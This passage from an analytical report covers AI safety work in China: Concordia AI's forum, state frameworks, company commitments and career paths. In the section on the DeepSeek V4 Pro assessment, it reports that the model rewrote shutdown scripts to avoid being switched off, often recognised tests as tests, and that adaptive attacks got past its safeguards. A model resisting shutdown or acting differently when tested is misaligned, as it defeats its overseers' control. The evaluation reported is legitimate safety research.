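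Concordia AI may have helped build the official interest in safety, but that interest has causes older than its forum. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. They say safety became a legitimate policy topic in 2023, when prominent Chinese figures attended the Bletchley summit and signed a public statement on extinction risk from AI. Both events came before Concordia AI's first forum at WAIC. Singer and colleagues also think the government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions.

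The media coverage, by contrast, clearly resulted from the forum. CCTV, CRI and Xinhua's website all reported on the 2026 event. These state outlets were willing to present warnings about agents escaping control as respectable expert opinion.

But the organisers helped set the tone of the coverage. The financial outlet Yicai carried CCTV's item at 9:40 on the morning of the forum. The item listed all five results and described the speakers, so CCTV had probably written it from material prepared in advance. Without similar reports from 2024 and 2025, the coverage also can't show whether acceptance has grown.

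### Joint work with state-backed bodies

The best evidence that safety work has gained standing in China is Shanghai AI Lab's co-authorship of the 2025 framework. The laboratory is state-backed and builds its own models, yet it accepted Concordia AI, a private organisation, as co-author on a document about when to stop building them. It later extended the tests, which suggests that it takes the framework seriously.

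The WAIC forum can't have started this partnership, which dates from 2023, and there is no evidence that the partnership would have ended without the annual meetings. In 2026, Concordia AI released its results jointly with "relevant institutions and companies", according to Economic Information Daily, which doesn't name any, so it is unclear whether Concordia AI has gained more official partners.

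### Do official rules share these concerns?

The evidence that safety work has standing in China became much stronger in September 2026, when China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The new version explicitly adds loss-of-control risks, according to Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The framework comes from TC260, the standards body where Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai help lead the AI safety group. Chinese officials have also announced plans for legislation that would cover AI's full life cycle.

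The forum could plausibly have influence because some of its participants also serve on the committee. But Zhou and Wei help run that committee and didn't need Concordia AI's forum to bring their views into it. They may have raised the forum's standing more than it raised theirs.

Similar ideas reached officials by other routes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a proposal by some 40 experts to manage frontier risks through the United Nations. They wrote it for the World Internet Conference, China's most prominent event on internet governance. Zeng Yi, a speaker at the 2024 forum, co-led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Diplomacy also added pressure. The new framework appeared in the same month that Xi met President Trump in Washington, with AI on the agenda.

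Critics reply that development still comes first. AI Frontiers calls frontier safety secondary to AI development and economic growth, both at home and in diplomacy. Graylin, who attended WAIC 2026, heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain traction, while cooperation against people who misuse AI in cyberattacks or weapons might. Even Tse told Sixth Tone that the growing discussion in China was about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, which fall under the security sense of *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security.

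Graylin's assessment came before version 3.0, which counts against its more pessimistic part but doesn't refute the general point. In the same month, American AI executives called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier development, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Thorbecke's earlier Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

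A government can list loss of control in a technical framework, assign people to study it and still refuse to slow AI development. Lee reports that at the September summit the two countries agreed on a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither agreed to any limit on development. Safety work has official standing in China as a kind of engineering and risk management, but much less as a reason to build fewer or weaker models.

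### What the companies do

For a long time, company conduct was the weakest evidence that safety work had standing in China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that the AI Industry Alliance had organised with CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be transparent about their models, and support frontier safety research.

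CnAISDA presented an updated version of the commitments at its plenary in July 2025, with five more signatories and a new promise to take part in international exchanges. The new version broadened the research promise to preventing risks in "frontier fields", but it no longer mentioned agents and didn't define the risks. CAICT also published 43 examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI called them "relatively generic", and they give little detail about what any one company does.

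AI Frontiers adds that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. This is hard to reconcile with Concordia AI's account, in which the five newcomers joined the original 17. DeepSeek may have stayed on the list as a 2024 signatory without endorsing the new text. AI Frontiers also found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the separate commitments it made at the Seoul summit, though compliance was patchy everywhere. In December 2025, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) similarly criticized Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and three Western developers because their leaders spoke openly about existential risk but the companies had no concrete plans to address it. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

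Then several companies changed their approach within a few months. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of a new model. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and then released its weights in stages. Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, although the laboratory leaders Graylin met described this as a business decision. DeepSeek, whose absence had drawn comment a year earlier, paid an outside organisation to test its V4 Pro model for severe risks.

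That organisation was Concordia AI. Its testing work is the closest link between the forum's host and a change in a leading developer's practice, but there is no evidence that the two sides arranged the commission at a forum. Years of public events probably helped make Concordia AI a safe choice for DeepSeek. Thorbecke attributes the wider shift to the debate abroad and growing pressure at home, including the coming legislation, and doesn't mention WAIC.

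### Does the official platform limit criticism?

Concordia AI depends on an official conference that its founder advises, so it might be expected to go easy on Chinese companies. Readers can easily check whether it does, because it publishes results by name.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) includes several findings unfavorable to DeepSeek. In tests without added guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off, compared with 12% with guardrails. The results without guardrails matter because the model is open-weight, so others can run it without them. When attackers adapted their methods to get past its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. It was also clearly worse than the other models tested at avoiding persuasion on harmful topics.

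DeepSeek paid for the work, but Concordia AI says the two agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, which makes the publication of the findings more significant. The monitoring platform also publishes frank findings about Chinese model families.

One reason for caution is that the model often showed signs of recognising the shutdown tests as tests, so the 40% may not reflect its behaviour in ordinary use. Another is that the overall verdict was fairly favourable to DeepSeek. Concordia AI found the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the leading models in all five areas and its safety much better than its predecessor's. DeepSeek had also chosen to be tested, and a company that expected a disastrous result could avoid testing.

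Criticising a company is also safer than criticising the government, and Concordia AI's published remarks about the government are milder. It complained that nobody was in charge of WAIC's action plan and that the company commitments were vague. Both complaints concern how well official policy works rather than whether it is right, and both appeared in an English-language newsletter written mainly for readers outside China.

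## What does the strategy mean for someone considering an AI safety career in China?

The most detailed career advice is 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, which reviews jobs inside China and abroad. 80,000 Hours thinks work in this field is likely to be one of the most promising China-related careers, but after a "shallow investigation" it rates the path only "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent". The review lists Chinese employers as of 2026, but some of its figures date from 2021, and it doesn't mention Concordia AI or WAIC.

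The argument for this career path is that the problem is large and few people work on it. A country that slows down to make AI safer bears all the disadvantages but shares the benefits with everyone else, so 80,000 Hours expects too little coordination unless people work at it. It guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance, and that under a tenth of them, or fewer than 100, were trying to improve coordination between China and the West. The guess draws on an October 2021 count at GovAI and the Partnership on AI, where three of the 60 staff across both organisations worked on China. Neither organisation is Chinese, so the estimate is a poor guide to how crowded the field is inside China.

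80,000 Hours also expects the typical person on this path to have little impact. To have a large impact, someone must be in a position to influence an important decision and have the judgement to improve it. AI must also turn out to matter as much as people fear or hope, and coordination must be possible but not bound to happen anyway. If the four conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance (an invented figure), all four would hold about 6% of the time. 80,000 Hours recommends the path because the impact in those cases could be very large, and because knowledge of China is useful in other jobs.

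This career path suits people who have strong Mandarin and English, build networks easily and know when not to act alone. 80,000 Hours stresses the last quality because one person's clumsy attempt to help could set back everyone else in the field.

### Where the jobs are

80,000 Hours describes nine routes. The table groups the main ones by employer and adds organisations like Concordia AI.

| Employer | Daily work | What helps an applicant | Source of influence |
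|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI or similar | Reports, events, advice to companies, meetings with foreign experts | Mandarin and English, policy writing, contacts | Trust among officials, laboratories and foreigners |
| University or Shanghai AI Lab | Experiments, papers, supervising students | A strong graduate degree and publications | Research results, former students, later advice to officials |
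| Company safety team | Attacking models, building safeguards, compliance | Engineering or legal experience | A say over products that people use |
| CAICT or a standards group | Testing models, drafting standards | A technical degree from a top Chinese university, usually citizenship | Tests and rules that apply to many companies |
| Think tank abroad | Reports, briefings, unofficial dialogues | Mandarin, international relations or China studies | Western policymakers and media |

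Concordia AI's staff do several of these jobs at once. Brian Tse said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Chinese AI* that they sit on national standards committees, advise government bodies, help AI companies write safety frameworks, and run forums. Kwan Yee Ng's work there has included managing its dealings with the United Nations and unofficial diplomatic dialogues, according to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*. In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco on China's approach to safety, according to Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (2026). The work also involves routine logistics, and 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* lists dealing with vendors and invitations among the duties of people who plan such events.

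Universities are probably the best place for a technical researcher to look first. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, and it is unclear how much money reaches independent researchers. 80,000 Hours suggests that junior researchers choose a group that already does safety work, such as Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab. Senior researchers could start a safety project at any well-funded laboratory.

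Company jobs often involve anquan in its security sense. Randstad, a recruitment firm, advertised for an engineer in Hong Kong to turn safety research into working systems for an unnamed client. The duties included building defences, scanning for vulnerabilities and improving reinforcement learning. Applicants needed a relevant degree and at least two years' experience, but Randstad also welcomed machine-learning engineers who wanted to move into safety. Legal Tech Roles' *AI Safety Specialist (AI Engineering)* lists a 2026 post in China that involved attacking language models to find weaknesses and filtering what agents do with their tools.

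There are non-engineering jobs too. DeepSeek has advertised compliance work under titles like "AGI Legal Counsel", according to 80,000 Hours, and Tencent and Alibaba have policy research institutes. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had a new safety department.

CAICT offers the most direct connection to government because it reports to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. 80,000 Hours says the best candidates for think tanks and institutes of this kind come from universities such as Peking, Tsinghua or Renmin. A first degree in computer science helps more than one in the humanities, and a postgraduate degree in public policy also helps.

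Someone who hopes to write standards on loss of control should look closely at the agenda of the standards body TC260. Its priorities for 2026, as Concordia AI listed them, include agent safety and guardrails, but also data protection and AI services that imitate people. TC260's AI safety group also has vice-chairs from China's computer emergency response centre and a police research institute.

### What working in the mainstream asks of people

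An organisation that wants Chinese officials and scientists to treat safety as normal professional work needs staff they will take seriously. The first requirement is language, though the level needed depends on the job. For a research post in Singapore, Concordia AI's *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance* required professional-level Mandarin reading and listening, and experience of writing and presenting policy analysis in English. A foreigner who studied Chinese seriously could meet that requirement. Chairing a panel of Chinese officials would take much better Chinese, and 80,000 Hours thinks people will struggle to advance in China-based jobs without strong Chinese and an understanding of the culture.

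Domestic credentials also help. Ng worked with Wang Jisi, a professor at Peking University's Institute for International and Strategic Studies, before joining Concordia AI. Tse started in AI at Tsinghua, then advised OpenAI on the release of early language models, and later helped the Beijing Academy of AI write ethics principles. Both had experience inside Chinese institutions as well as foreign contacts.

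A background in effective altruism may do more harm than good. In *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, a blog post from about 2023, the pseudonymous writer Lao Mein calls effective altruism "a toxic brand" in China because people distrust the idea of altruism itself. Lao Mein would rather pay researchers well and let them tell their friends. This is one person's opinion, but it matches older advice from 80,000 Hours to rely on expert connections instead of outreach.

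Political tact affects the content of the work as well as its wording. Lee writes that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, which could endanger their business, than about future dangerous capabilities. Safety employees may therefore have to help enforce those rules. Anyone unwilling to do that should ask about it before accepting a job.

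The work also takes patience. 80,000 Hours warns that a lab sometimes takes safety seriously only after a prominent incident, so an employee may spend years building contacts before anyone wants their advice. Someone who joined Concordia AI in 2023 and left after two years would have missed its test for DeepSeek. Even someone who stayed couldn't say how much their own work had contributed.

### Beijing or a think tank abroad?

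A bilingual graduate with a policy degree and two years' experience might be choosing between a safety organisation in Beijing and a Western think tank. Two real job advertisements give an idea of the terms, though they are for different kinds of specialist.

In 2025 Concordia AI sought a researcher on AI and biosecurity to analyse threats, study ways to reduce them and build partnerships. According to the listing *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity* on an effective altruism jobs board, the post paid US$76,000–108,000 and required at least 70% of the year in the Beijing office. The board used AI to write its summary of the job and labels the job part-time, so an applicant would want to check the details. The summary doesn't cover visas.

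The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, advertised for a manager and one or two researchers on its international strategy team. The jobs were permanent and remote, and IAPS could hire in most countries, according to its *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*. It preferred people who lived in or would move to Washington, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and paid more there.

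The IAPS job is easier to fit around the rest of a person's life, but the Beijing job offers daily contact with Chinese experts, which is harder to get from abroad. 80,000 Hours noted in its older guide that effective altruism organisations struggled to find people with such connections.

The choice should probably depend on citizenship and later plans. An American who hopes to work in national security should start with the think tank. Only US citizens can get a US security clearance. 80,000 Hours cites Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who has suggested that long stays in China or close contact with Chinese nationals could make a clearance harder to get. The evidence is mixed, though, because the Boren Awards, which fund language study for future federal employees, list China among their preferred destinations.

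A Chinese citizen who wants to influence Chinese standards has good reason to choose Beijing. Citizenship matters most in jobs close to the Chinese government, and security clearance requirements would rule out some American jobs, though 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of jobs at the think tanks it lists to require a clearance.

For someone with neither passport, nationality matters less in work on coordination between China and the West. China introduced a K visa in October 2025 to make it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to work there. Concordia AI's Singapore post was a middle option that involved spending at least half the year in Singapore, and Concordia AI preferred citizens or permanent residents. The duties included planning events in Singapore similar to the 2024 WAIC forum. A graduate who is still unsure could try a short research project or contract work before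 moving.

### The arguments over working on safety in China

Few people have written about WAIC as a reason to choose or avoid such a career. The published arguments concern AI safety work in China generally, or relations between the two governments, so they apply only indirectly to the forum's staff.

One worry is that safety workers will help China build more powerful AI. 80,000 Hours warns that a safety employee at a Chinese company might reduce the risks or "simply accelerate the technology" and worsen the race. Randstad's post shows how this could happen, since an engineer who improves reinforcement learning to make a model safer can use the same methods to make it more capable. Lao Mein describes a similar risk between governments, in which Beijing could accept American safety research and use it to advance its own models.

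Lao Mein still wants more paid safety research in China, arguing that Beijing listens mainly to Chinese experts and that a community of respected researchers could therefore change elite opinion. Lao Mein considers this more urgent than the research results. A reader replied that Chinese leaders could judge the basic arguments for themselves and that the language barrier explained most of the lack of activity. Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety. By 2025, Tse could cite 31 research groups that had each published several papers, so the field has grown well beyond what Lao Mein described.

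80,000 Hours recommends judging the risk case by case. It tells applicants to look for leaders who already care about the dangers, talk to current staff, and ask whether the same or worse would happen if they didn't join. Applicants can easily answer that last question in their own favour. Testing models for dangerous abilities probably adds less to the models' power than training them does, so a worried applicant might prefer an evaluation job.

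Official priorities could also take over the work. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that regulators in China usually end up serving political or industry interests. It cites the securities regulator, which blocked the finance company Ant Group's share sale in 2020 at the prompting of central authorities. Employees of a state-affiliated testing organization could face similar pressure, though the essay's claim is about regulators.

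The security ministry's priorities show what that pressure might favour. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named six main risks from AI, including threats to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Lee adds that Chen began with political security and proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology, but did not propose a slowdown. Lee judges that China's frontier-risk community has far less authority than its security and industrial agencies.

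80,000 Hours sees an advantage in the same closeness to the state, because researchers at government-affiliated institutes can reach policymakers more directly than many of their British and American counterparts can. How much they can do with that access will depend on whether the ministry wants advice on frontier risks or only on the risks it already worries about.

Workers may also attract suspicion from either government. American authorities have increased their scrutiny of Chinese researchers, and Britain has vetted Chinese postgraduates in AI since 2020. The United States also restricts trade with Zhipu, Huawei, SenseTime and the Beijing Academy of AI, so a job at any of them could make it harder to work with American partners later. When Maxwell reported on Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI, the Trump administration was considering whether to require American companies to disclose their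 use of Chinese models. American researchers still wanted to meet the delegation, and Ng said they were especially interested in whether China would slow down if the United States did.

Former American officials have defended contact on grounds of national interest, arguing that official safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument might satisfy a sceptic in Congress, but it could make a Chinese security official more suspicious of people who take part in such exchanges.

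In China, studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify a citizen from some public jobs, such as police posts. Foreigners who handle sensitive government information risk prosecution under the State Secrets Law. China imposed sanctions on the Mercator Institute for China Studies in 2021, which shows that analysts abroad can lose access to the country they study. 80,000 Hours advises people considering a move to another country or employer to first speak to staff at the places where they might later want to work.
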